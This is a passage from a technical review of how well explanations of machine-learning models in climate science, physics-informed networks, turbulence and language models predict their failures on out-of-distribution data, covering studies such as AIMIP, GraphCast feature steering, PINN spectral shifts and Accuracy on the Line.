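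Chapman and colleagues attribute the cold bias to missing ice processes. The emulator receives no information about sea ice, so it can't account for ice retreating and exposing the ocean. This explanation is plausible, and the list of inputs would have been enough to predict errors near the poles. But they also cite missing ice to explain why the emulator is too warm over Greenland in the present climate. Because the explanation covers errors in both directions, it needs more detail before anyone can use it to predict whether a new error will be warm or cold. They offered it after seeing the results and didn't derive it from the network's internals.

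NeuralGCM uses a conventional solver for large-scale air motion and a neural network for the remaining processes. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralGCM's developers found plausible responses to warming of 1 and 2 K but departures from physical expectations at 4 K. Zhang and Merlis later argued that the conventional solver constrains the response to warming. Their explanation relies on equations that people wrote, so it reveals little about what the network learned.

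Those earlier tests used single simulations, so Chen and colleagues ran several for each amount of warming, including 20 one-year runs at each of +1, +2, +3 and +4 K and longer runs at +2 and +4 K. Average temperature and rainfall, and the main winds in the lower atmosphere, responded much as they did in conventional models. Warming at upper levels and winds in the stratosphere differed more. The researchers looked for causes, but they found the errors by comparing simulations rather than predicting them from the network.

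They count only warming of 3 and 4 K as out of distribution, because sea temperatures in most places rarely vary by more than 2 K from year to year. But the historical record never shows a 2 K rise in every ocean at once, so this cutoff is reasonable only when each location is considered separately.

### Eight emulators, one experiment

Comparing several emulators makes it easier to test explanations for their failures. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere from six research groups. The models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. None received carbon dioxide concentrations, which rise so steadily that a network can use them to tell the date and memorise when particular events, such as major El Niños, occurred.

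No observations exist for a world with uniformly warmer seas, but physical models consistently predict that the air over the ocean would warm by about as much as the water, and the air over land by more. Some AI models reproduced this pattern, while others implausibly predicted that the land would cool.

Henn and colleagues considered whether the difference came from how each model fills in sea-surface temperature over land. A network that receives warmer values over the ocean but unchanged values over land might respond to the contrast as if the land were cold.

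| Model | Value in place of sea temperature over land | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Historical average, left unchanged | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | 290 K, left unchanged | Land cools |
| MD-1.5 | Historical average, left unchanged | Land cools |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from nearby seas, then raised with them | Plausible |
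| ACE2.1 | The model's own land surface temperature | Land cools |
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Learned values for land and ice | Plausible |

The explanation fits only some of the models. cBottle cooled the land, but ArchesWeather didn't, even though both used unchanged values. ACE2.1 failed despite avoiding artificial sea temperatures, as NeuralGCM also did. Henn and colleagues conclude that other factors must matter, such as how strongly an architecture responds to changes over a large area. Researchers could measure that response in each trained network before running a warm simulation, but Henn and colleagues don't use such a measurement to forecast the results.

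How well a model captured recent warming is a simpler sign, and it matches the failures better. ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 captured the warming of 2015–2024 less well than the other models, and the same three cooled the land. If three of six groups' models fail, a sign unrelated to the failures would pick out the right three one time in 20. The match is suggestive, but it comes from comparing results that were already known. Future emulators can be tested this way without access to their weights.

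Although most of the AI models reproduced the average historical climate more closely than the conventional model in the comparison did, the review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats historical performance as a necessary but insufficient test.

ACE2.1 may have trouble with recent warming because it doesn't receive carbon dioxide as an input, since a similar version that did receive it followed the historical trend. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) likewise found that ACE2 matched other models on Arctic warming. This success could depend on carbon dioxide and sea temperature rising together, as they did throughout the training period. If so, the emulator might respond wrongly when only one of them changes.

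*Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) examined ACE2's sensitivity to sea temperature more directly. The researchers trained it to imitate a conventional model, then warmed one patch of ocean at a time and recorded the change in radiation at the top of the atmosphere. If the response is linear, the total change is

ΔR = Σ_i (∂R/∂T_i) · ΔT_i,

where ΔT_i is the warming of patch i. If one patch changes R by −0.2 units per kelvin and another by +0.1, warming both by 2 K changes it by −0.2 units in total.

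The map of sensitivities was broadly similar to the conventional model's, but differed significantly for some patches, especially in the subtropical northeast Pacific. The paper suggests that the training data contained too few patterns of sea temperature. The map is a linear approximation of the trained emulator, so it could be used to forecast the response to any new pattern of warming. The paper used it only to reconstruct historical changes in radiation, which it did reasonably well, so its value for warmer climates remains untested.

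### Networks that learn from emissions

Another kind of emulator predicts climate directly from emissions. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three such networks on simulations of 1850–2014 and tested them on two futures up to 2100. ClimaX, a transformer already trained on other climate simulations, was the most accurate but also the most sensitive to the shift to future conditions. In the high-emissions future, its temperature error rose by 6 to 8 per cent, while the errors of the two simpler networks fell by 3 to 5 per cent. Rainfall errors rose for all three, by up to 8.44 per cent.

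These percentages are weak evidence about good emulators, because all three networks had errors of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 even on historical data, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for leading emulators, and a network that fits poorly has less accuracy to lose. Navarro and colleagues suggest that ClimaX is more sensitive because its attention links distant places, whereas the simpler networks mainly use local patterns. They treat this as a hypothesis and didn't examine the attention or use it to predict the errors.

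### Looking inside AI weather models

Researchers have only recently begun to study the internals of these models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied interpretability methods extensively to AI weather models, and offers software for exploring their activations. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) introduces a more flexible kind of SAE for finding climate features in them. These papers help researchers find and describe features, an earlier step than forecasting a model's errors in a new climate.

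Some climate studies connect explanations with generalisation. *Transferability and explainability of deep learning emulators for regional climate model projections* (2023) compared two ways of training regional emulators. One produced maps of influential inputs that centred on the target location and were similar for two different global models, while the other produced maps that were often misplaced and varied with the global model. The paper presents the consistent maps as a reason for confidence. However, the maps describe the training period, and they would provide a forecast only if someone used them to predict errors outside that period.

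*Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (2025) builds an emulator whose internal variables should correspond to causes of climate variability, and argues that this structure helps the emulator generalise to new scenarios. The paper leaves the effects of human emissions to future work, so the emulator has not yet been tested on the change that matters most for projections.

The most detailed test of internal features concerns unusual storms instead of a warmer climate. Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, studied GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind that tends to underestimate how quickly tropical cyclones intensify. They used an SAE to find one feature associated with convection and another associated with rotating air near the surface. If these features help the model intensify a storm, strengthening them should reduce its error. At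 each six-hour step, they changed a feature's activation from f to

f_new = f + (α − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0),

where f_normal is its usual activation without a storm. If f is 5 and f_normal is 2, setting α to 0 lowers the activation to 2, while setting it to 2 raises the activation to 8.

Across seven storms, returning either feature to its normal level reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 to 3 hPa. Doing the same to unrelated features that were active just as often had almost no effect. When the researchers chose the best α for each storm afterwards, strengthening the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51 per cent, and strengthening the rotation feature reduced it by a median of 42 per cent.

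Those gains depend on hindsight. Gu and Last therefore also chose α for each storm using only the other six.

| Method | Median pressure error |
|---|---|
| Unedited forecast | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature strengthened | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature strengthened | 2.5 hPa |
| Average error of the other storms added as a correction | 2.3 hPa |

The convection edit made forecasts worse. The rotation edit carried over well to new storms, but a simple correction that ignores the network's internals did slightly better. The errors are measured against ERA5, which understates the depth of these storms by more than 40 hPa, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate forecast of the real storm.

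Features without a physical meaning can also affect a forecast, so it is risky to inspect only those labelled "convection" or "rotation". GraphCast divides the globe into a mesh, and one feature stayed active at the same points of the mesh even when the researchers rotated all the weather to different longitudes. Ablating it raised the error in two-day forecasts of a standard measure of large-scale air pressure patterns by 19 per cent.

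Gu and Last propose checking whether a feature's activity in the unedited forecast predicts how much to strengthen it. If it does, researchers could decide how much to strengthen the feature for a new storm before knowing how the storm develops.

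## Physics-informed networks and extracted equations

Beucler and colleagues used knowledge of the atmosphere to choose inputs that change little with warming. Training a physics-informed neural network (PINN) uses physical knowledge more directly, by penalising outputs that break a known equation. The equation still holds beyond the training data, so we might expect the network to remain accurate there too.

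### What the training loss leaves open

Take the equation du/dt = −u with the starting value u(0) = 1. Its solution is e^(−t). A PINN for this problem receives a time t and returns an estimate û(t). If it trains on times between 0 and 1, it minimises

L = [û(0) − 1]² + (1/N) Σᵢ [û′(tᵢ) + û(tᵢ)]².

The first term is the data error, which here covers only the starting value but can also include measurements. The second is the average squared residual, where the residual is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. Training evaluates the residual at N time points tᵢ between 0 and 1. Software can calculate the derivative û′ directly from the network, so no one has to supply examples of the solution.

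This loss does not depend on what happens after t = 1. A function that equals e^(−t) up to t = 1 and e^(−t) + (t − 1)³ afterwards has zero loss, like the true solution, but at t = 2 it gives 1.135 instead of 0.135. A network could approximate either function closely. The equation determines the right answer at t = 2, and a conventional solver would find it by stepping forward from t = 1. The PINN doesn't do this, so its answer there depends on how its weights happen to continue the curve. A ReLU network would eventually continue in a straight line, while a tanh network, a common choice for PINNs, would eventually flatten out.

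Even where training applies the equation, a network can have a small residual and still give the wrong solution. The function u = 0 also satisfies du/dt = −u at every time, and only the data term rules it out. Wu, Aguiar and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier-Enhanced Features*, pre-train their networks on equations of this kind because their method might otherwise converge to zero.

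### High frequencies or shifting frequencies

At any moment, the solution of an equation in space and time is a curve that we can write as a sum of sine waves. Its frequency spectrum lists the size of each wave. Neural networks tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias. Bonfanti and colleagues had suspected that this explains why physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) extrapolate badly. If so, a PINN should fail when the solution contains high frequencies.

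In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, D'Amico-Wong and Qiu (2023) trained PINNs on times from 0 to 0.5 and evaluated them up to time 1. Errors grew large for Burgers' equation, in which a wave steepens into an abrupt front, and for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a material separating into two phases. They stayed small for a diffusion equation and a diffusion–reaction equation. Once a network fitted the training period well, adding layers, units, training points or training time made little difference to its extrapolation error.

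Three results count against high frequencies as the cause:

- Most of the extrapolation error was in the low frequencies. This is partly because those waves are larger, but it shows that the networks got the slowly varying part of the solution wrong too.
- Networks designed to learn high frequencies more easily did no better on Burgers' equation. Their relative errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 for a standard network.
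- The researchers constructed equations with the solution e^(−t) · Σⱼ sin(jx)/j, where j runs from 1 to K. Raising K adds higher frequencies, but PINNs still extrapolated well.

High frequencies make a solution harder to fit within the training period, and Wu and colleagues address this problem. Fesser and colleagues study what happens after that period. In the constructed equations, all the waves shrink at the same rate, so their relative sizes stay constant, whereas in Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation these sizes change over time. Fesser and colleagues call this change a spectral shift and argue that PINNs fail to predict it.

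### Measuring a spectral shift

To compare two times, Fesser and colleagues divide each spectrum by its total, so that it lists shares instead of sizes. They add up the shares from the lowest frequency to the highest, which gives cumulative distributions F₁ and F₂. The Wasserstein distance between them is

W = Σₖ |F₁(k) − F₂(k)|,

where k runs over the frequencies. The weighted Wasserstein–Fourier distance combines this value for every pair of a time s in the training period and a time t after it:

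WWF = Σₛ Σₜ (T_max + s − t) · W(s, t),

where T_max is the end of the test period. The weight is larger for times that are closer together.

Suppose a solution has three waves, with sizes 6, 3 and 1 at time 0.5, so their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the cumulative values are 0.6, 0.9 and 1. At time 0.75 the sizes are 2, 2 and 1, so the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the cumulative values are 0.4, 0.8 and 1. W is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3. If T_max is 1, the weight is 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, and this pair of times adds 0.225 to the total. If all three waves had halved in size instead, the shares would be unchanged and the pair would add nothing.

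The researchers then trained PINNs on 50 versions of Burgers' equation with different viscosities and on 50 versions of the Allen–Cahn equation. In both families, larger distances went with larger extrapolation errors. They also tested two more complex equations. The nonlinear Schrödinger equation has a clear spectral shift, so they expected poor extrapolation. The largest relative errors were 0.94 for the real part of the solution and 4.27 for the imaginary part, where the error was more than four times the size of the solution. The Beltrami flow, an exact solution of the equations of fluid motion, has no shift, and its errors were only 0.006 to 0.013. Both results fit the account, but two correct predictions of whether extrapolation would be good or bad are limited evidence.

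The distance does not measure the overall size of the waves, so it is zero whenever they all decay at the same rate, however fast. But when Fesser and colleagues made the decay faster, extrapolation error rose, and it rose more than when they added frequencies. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that error grew exponentially after the training period for all four of the simpler equations, including the two with no spectral shift. A spectral shift therefore accounts for much of the difference between equations but not for all of the error.

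A more basic problem with using the distance to forecast error is that calculating it requires the true solution throughout the test period, and anyone who has that solution can measure the network's error directly. The idea is more useful as a rule of thumb. Someone who knows that a wave will steepen into a front can expect larger errors without having to solve the equation.

The distance is also the same for every network trained on a given equation, because it describes the equation's solution and not the network. It therefore can't explain any of the variation in error between those networks. In one experiment with Burgers' equation, 15 networks that differed only in random seed had an average relative error of 0.383, with a standard deviation of 0.143.

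### Training on related equations first

Fesser and colleagues used the account to choose a remedy. They trained a network on three versions of Burgers' equation with different viscosities, then froze all but the last layer and trained that layer on a fourth version. They hoped the frozen layers had learned how spectra shift in this family of equations. They did the same with related versions of other equations. The table gives the average relative error for times after the training period.

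| Equation | No pre-training | Pre-trained on times 0 to 0.5 | Pre-trained on times 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.383 | 0.189 | 0.072 |
| Schrödinger, real part | 0.944 | 0.630 | 0.423 |
| Schrödinger, imaginary part | 4.276 | 2.963 | 2.074 |
| Diffusion–reaction | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 82 per cent is for Burgers' equation with pre-training on the full period. That network had already trained on the later times for closely related equations, so it had to extrapolate less. The middle column is the fairer test and shows a 51 per cent reduction. Pre-training also worsened the fit within the training period.

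Pre-training didn't help with the diffusion–reaction equation, which has no spectral shift. This agrees with the explanation, but the error was already so small that almost no remedy could have reduced it much.

### Vortices that stop forming

When a fluid flows past a cylinder fast enough, vortices break away from alternate sides. Whether this vortex shedding occurs depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. In *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, Chuang and Barba (2023) trained physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) at a Reynolds number of 200, where shedding should occur, and compared them with a conventional solver.

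In the solver's simulation, vortex shedding began at about time 75. A PINN that received only the equations, the initial flow and the boundary conditions matched the solver until then, but its predicted flow never began to shed vortices. It gave a drag coefficient of 0.95, compared with the solver's 1.38. Another PINN received 16 snapshots of the solver's flow from times 125 to 140, about three shedding cycles, and training enforced the equations from 125 to 200. While it had data, it reproduced the shedding, but too weakly. By time 144 it had stopped producing new vortices, and the flow gradually became steady. For times before 125, its output was meaningless.

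We would expect the failure before time 125 from the form of the loss, because training applied neither data nor equations there. The equations did apply after time 140, so the failure there needs another explanation. Delcey, Regan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-free continuous-time physics-informed neural networks for vortex shedding*, explain that a steady, symmetric flow also satisfies the equations and the boundary conditions at every moment. It violates only the initial condition, so it is the equivalent of u = 0 in this problem.

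Chuang and Barba suspect that spectral bias draws the network towards the steady flow, because a steady flow has the lowest possible frequency in time. To investigate, they split the flow between times 125 and 140 into modes, which are patterns that each oscillate at one frequency and grow or decay at a fixed rate. The solver's strong modes stayed almost constant in size. The network's output also contained several strong modes that decayed, and Chuang and Barba suggest that these may have stopped the shedding.

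This analysis uses only the period with data, so someone could have used it to make a forecast, but the forecast would probably have been wrong. The network's main shedding mode was nearly as strong as the solver's (0.18 compared with 0.20) and hardly decayed. If we extend all the modes forward in time, the decaying ones disappear and the shedding continues. Chuang and Barba caution that the method is a linear approximation and may not describe the flow after time 140. The spectral-shift account wouldn't obviously have given a warning either, since a repeating flow has much the same spatial frequencies in every cycle.

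PINNs can produce vortex shedding without data if they are trained differently. Delcey and colleagues divided time into 145 short windows, each about 7 per cent of a shedding cycle, and trained a separate network on each in turn, starting from the flow at the end of the previous window. They also broke the symmetry by making the initial flow faster on one side of the cylinder. At a Reynolds number of 100, the shedding frequency and average drag agreed with a conventional solver to within 0.5 per cent. The earlier failures were therefore not a limit of PINNs in general. But this result isn't extrapolation, because every moment lies inside some network's training window.

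The windows caused a new error, which Delcey and colleagues traced to the equations. With the simplest way of joining windows, the lift on the cylinder jumped at every boundary, typically by 19 per cent of its normal amplitude. The pressure was discontinuous there, although the velocity was continuous. No equation governs how pressure changes over time, so fixing the velocity at the start of a window determines the pressure only indirectly, and training enforced that link weakly. When the researchers carried the pressure over between windows and added the missing constraint to the loss, the typical jump in lift fell to 0.9 per cent. Carrying over the pressure without the constraint removed most of the jump but left abrupt changes in the slope of the lift, while the constraint alone left jumps of 11 per cent.

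These controls make the diagnosis convincing, but it came from studying the equations and the loss rather than the trained weights. The diagnosis also didn't make PINNs an efficient way to simulate the flow. In Chuang and Barba's study, training took 28 to 33.5 hours on a modern graphics processor, while the conventional solver took 1.7 hours on a much older one.

### Choosing which layers to retrain

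Some research on turbulence does examine the trained network. In *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks to estimate the effect of small eddies on a coarse simulation, much as a parameterisation does in a climate model. They then moved each network to a different flow. In the first case, the Reynolds number rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In the second, the forcing that drives the flow acted on much larger scales. In the third, the flow changed from decaying turbulence to forced turbulence.

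The networks did poorly on the new flows, but retraining one or two layers with a tenth as many examples closed the gap. The second of 11 layers was the best single layer to retrain in all three cases, although researchers usually retrain the layers nearest the output, on the theory that earlier layers learn general features. In the case that switched to sustained turbulence, retraining the tenth layer hardly helped.

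To find out why, Subel and colleagues analysed the networks' kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across its input. A kernel's Fourier transform shows which wavelengths it lets through. A kernel that averages three neighbouring values is a low-pass filter, because it leaves a constant signal unchanged but shrinks the alternating signal 1, −1, 1, −1 to a third of its size. Subtracting each value from the next removes the constant signal and doubles the alternating one, so a kernel that does this is a high-pass filter.

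Retraining the second layer turned several nearly inactive kernels into low-pass filters, while retraining the tenth mostly produced more complex filters. The flows in each pair differed in their large-scale structure, which low-pass filters can pick up, so the second layer, unlike the tenth, could learn this difference.

This is one of the few explanations in fluid dynamics that connects particular weights to performance on new data. But it relies on comparing kernels before and after retraining, so it can explain which layer is best to retrain only once that is known. To choose a layer in advance, Subel and colleagues propose comparing the spectra of the old and new flows, then randomly changing one layer's weights and measuring how the error on the new flow changes. Low error that varies smoothly with the weights suggests that the layer will be easy to retrain.

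The second step does depend on the trained network, and it correctly favoured the early layers. Knowing which layers to retrain in advance could save a lot of work, because a network with 11 layers has 231 combinations of up to three layers. However, the researchers already knew the best layers when they tried the method, and the method needs some correct outputs from the new flow. The best single layer was also the same in all three cases, so a fixed rule of retraining the second layer would have done just as well. A stronger test would include a flow for which the best layer to retrain is a deep one.

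In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to an idealised ocean with either round eddies or long jets. They followed data from an unfamiliar flow through a nine-layer network and found that its weights made the signal too weak at successive stages, which made the output too weak as well. Retraining one layer corrected this. Their analysis located the error inside the network, but they already had data from the unfamiliar flow when they did it.

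### A formula that improves on its network

Another way to explain a network is to extract an equation from it. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) did this in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. They used graph neural networks, in which each object in a system sends numerical messages to others, and their training method favored messages that used only a few numbers. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for short formulas, to describe what the parts of the network computed.

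The method recovered known force laws from networks trained on simulated particles. It also produced a new formula for predicting the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. On out-of-distribution data, the extracted formula was more accurate than the network it came from.

This is a success for science, but it makes the formula a worse guide to the network. Let y be the true value for a new input, N the network's output and S the formula's. Then

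|N − S| ≥ |N − y| − |S − y|.

If the true value is 10, and the network gives 14 while the formula gives 10.5, then the network's error is 4 and the formula's is 0.5. Their outputs must differ by at least the gap between those errors, 3.5, and here they differ by exactly that. Anyone who used the formula to predict the network's output would be off by 3.5. The more the formula outperforms the network on new data, the less accurately it can predict the network's output there.

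The formula can outperform the network because the search favours short expressions, and many physical laws are short. Simplifying the network's computation can remove accidental details that helped it fit the training data but hurt its predictions elsewhere. This advantage would disappear if the true relation were long and irregular. Simplifying the bracket networks had the opposite effect because it removed something the full network needed on new strings.

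A practical way around the problem is to use the formula and discard the network. The formula's behaviour on new inputs is easy to work out, because anyone can read from it what happens when a mass doubles or a distance becomes very large. The formula may still be wrong for those inputs, but that now depends only on the physics.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Extraction can also fail to find any stable formula. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers compare this with Kepler, who described orbits accurately before Newton explained them with a law that also applied to other problems.

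To see whether the transformer had something like Newton's law, they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces as training data, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions.

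Each of the five samples of solar systems gave a different formula, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same procedure did recover the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

That comparison somewhat favors the second model. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have inferred that mass from positions. This might explain why the forces were the wrong size, but not why they had no consistent relation with distance. A search for short formulas will return something even when predictions are poor, and it may return a different formula for each sample, so the strange formulas shouldn't be read as laws that the transformer contains.

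The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect prediction of orbits didn't carry over to a closely related task. The researchers examined the network's outputs after fine-tuning, not its activations, so the original network may still have had a useful representation of the forces. Similarly, tests of the taxi models' routes had suggested an incoherent map, but later work found an accurate one inside the models.

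Architecture probably explains much of the contrast with Cranmer and colleagues. Their networks compute interactions between pairs of objects, and a force law has the same form. Vafa and colleagues cite a similar study in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a graph network and then recovered his law of gravity from it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likewise links the assumptions in a transformer's design to the world model it learns. Recovering a clean formula may therefore depend on what the designers already knew about the system.

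Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a model's failure to organise inputs by their true state predicts poor performance on new tasks. They used the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on a few labelled games and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels to calculate two scores: how often the model makes the same prediction for games that reach the same board, and how often it makes different predictions for games that reach different boards.

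A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. An identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the model better at using the board for new tasks. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Grouping boards this way is enough to predict legal moves but not to count the pieces.

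Across several architectures, models with better scores did better when the researchers fine-tuned them on new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board or along its edges. The comparison includes only a handful of models. The measurement requires repeated fine-tuning, and it uses only the models' predictions, so it doesn't show how the models compute them.

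## Forecasts that ignore mechanism

The simplest way to forecast a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data is to look at its accuracy on familiar data and at how other models with similar scores did on the unfamiliar data. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and it often works well.

### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on data from a new source. The points usually lay close to a straight line once they replaced each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 97.7 per cent about 2. The table gives R² for the transformed accuracies.

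| Training data | New source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | New photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | New photographs collected in a similar way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
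| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

Models generally did worse on the new source, but by a predictable amount. On several of these datasets, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it.

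Researchers have to test several models on a new source before they can fit the line. They can then use it to forecast another model's accuracy on that source from its ID score alone, but not to forecast accuracy on an untested source or which inputs a model will get wrong.

Miller and colleagues explain the straight line with a simple case. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy

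Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

On the new source, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. This leaves

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

which is the same line for every classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data should get about 87.5 per cent on the new source.

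The argument requires the classifier to be independent of the direction of the shift. It fails if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the classifier, or if pre-training data contain information about the new source. It can also fail when the pattern of correlations in the noise changes. Adding equal noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of 0.44, but noise that matched the photographs' correlations gave 0.93.

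The clearest failure was in medicine, where networks trained to detect tumours in tissue samples were tested on samples from another hospital that stained and imaged them differently. Among models with 95 per cent accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

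### A hundred models with the same score

Language models can vary as widely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On new MNLI examples, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

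They then used HANS, a test set built to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on these swapped pairs, and from 5 to 55 per cent across all the examples where the shortcut fails.

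MNLI accuracy barely distinguished these models, but some of their failures were still predictable. No model scored above 4 per cent on questions about passive sentences, such as whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Researchers built HANS expecting models trained on MNLI to learn the shortcut, so they could forecast these errors from the training data. The results on swapped subjects and objects varied much more between training runs.

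Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the weights of McCoy's models contain information about this difference. They mixed the weights of two models A and B,

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss of the mixture on familiar MNLI data. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and an equal mixture has a loss of 0.9, there is a barrier of 0.4 between them. Models that used the word-overlap shortcut had low barriers between one another, as did those that avoided it, but barriers between the two groups were high. Clusters based on these barriers predicted HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did, a common measure of how quickly loss rises around a model's weights.

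This forecast uses the trained weights without explaining what they compute. It needs many models, and someone has to test a few on HANS to learn which cluster generalises. The clusters also differed in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so the barriers may partly reflect how well each model had learned MNLI. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later joined parts of different BERT models to find where the two clusters diverge, but the models' HANS results were already known.

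### One unfamiliar test as a guide to another

If accuracy on familiar data isn't enough, a forecaster might use a model's accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset to predict its accuracy on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this approach in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), using OPT and OLMo2, two families of language models with up to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on one dataset of sentence pairs and, during training, repeatedly tested it on seven others, including HANS.

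Better models tend to do better on everything, which would make any two tests look related. The researchers therefore predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point in training and kept only the residual,

e = actual OOD score − predicted OOD score.

If the prediction is 70 per cent and the model scores 75, the residual is 5 points. The researchers then correlated the residuals from different test sets. Residuals from the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. Success on one unfamiliar test therefore did not reliably predict success on another. All the tests used the same kind of task, so the results may differ for other tasks.

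Other methods estimate accuracy from a model's outputs on unlabelled data from the new source. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when an irrelevant attribute is strongly correlated with the right answer in the training data. On groups of images without such a correlation, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance across five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the group. Information about a model's internals would be especially useful where these methods fail, because the model may be relying on a shortcut.

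### Seasons as a test of climate change

Climate forecasters have a more specific reason to expect that one shift will predict another, because the same physical laws apply in every season and in a warmer climate. Climate scientists already use the seasonal cycle this way for conventional models. For example, a model's response to melting snow each spring helps indicate how strongly snow loss will amplify the warming it projects.

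Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested this approach on 200 randomly chosen designs for small neural networks, which varied in size, learning rate and other settings. The networks estimated a month's rainfall at each location from the surface temperature, the total water vapour overhead and the height at which pressure falls to 500 millibars. The researchers trained each design twice, once on the cooler season to test it on the warmer one, and once on data from 1979–1988 to test it on 2019–2025. They excluded designs that fitted either training set poorly.

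In three of four regions, designs with lower error after the change of season also had significantly lower error after four decades of climate change. Each design's two errors come from different trained networks, so the result can help someone choose a design but doesn't forecast how a particular trained network will behave. The study also leaves out the control that Boglioni and colleagues used, so error on familiar data might have ranked the designs just as well.

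The proxy fails when climate change affects the networks so much less than a change of season does that the differences in their climate errors are mostly noise. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues suggest dividing each network's test error by its training error and checking how much this ratio varies between designs. They present this as a check that researchers can make in advance, but for climate change the ratio requires the error in the later climate, and only simulated data can provide that beforehand.

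### Errors that grow with the shift

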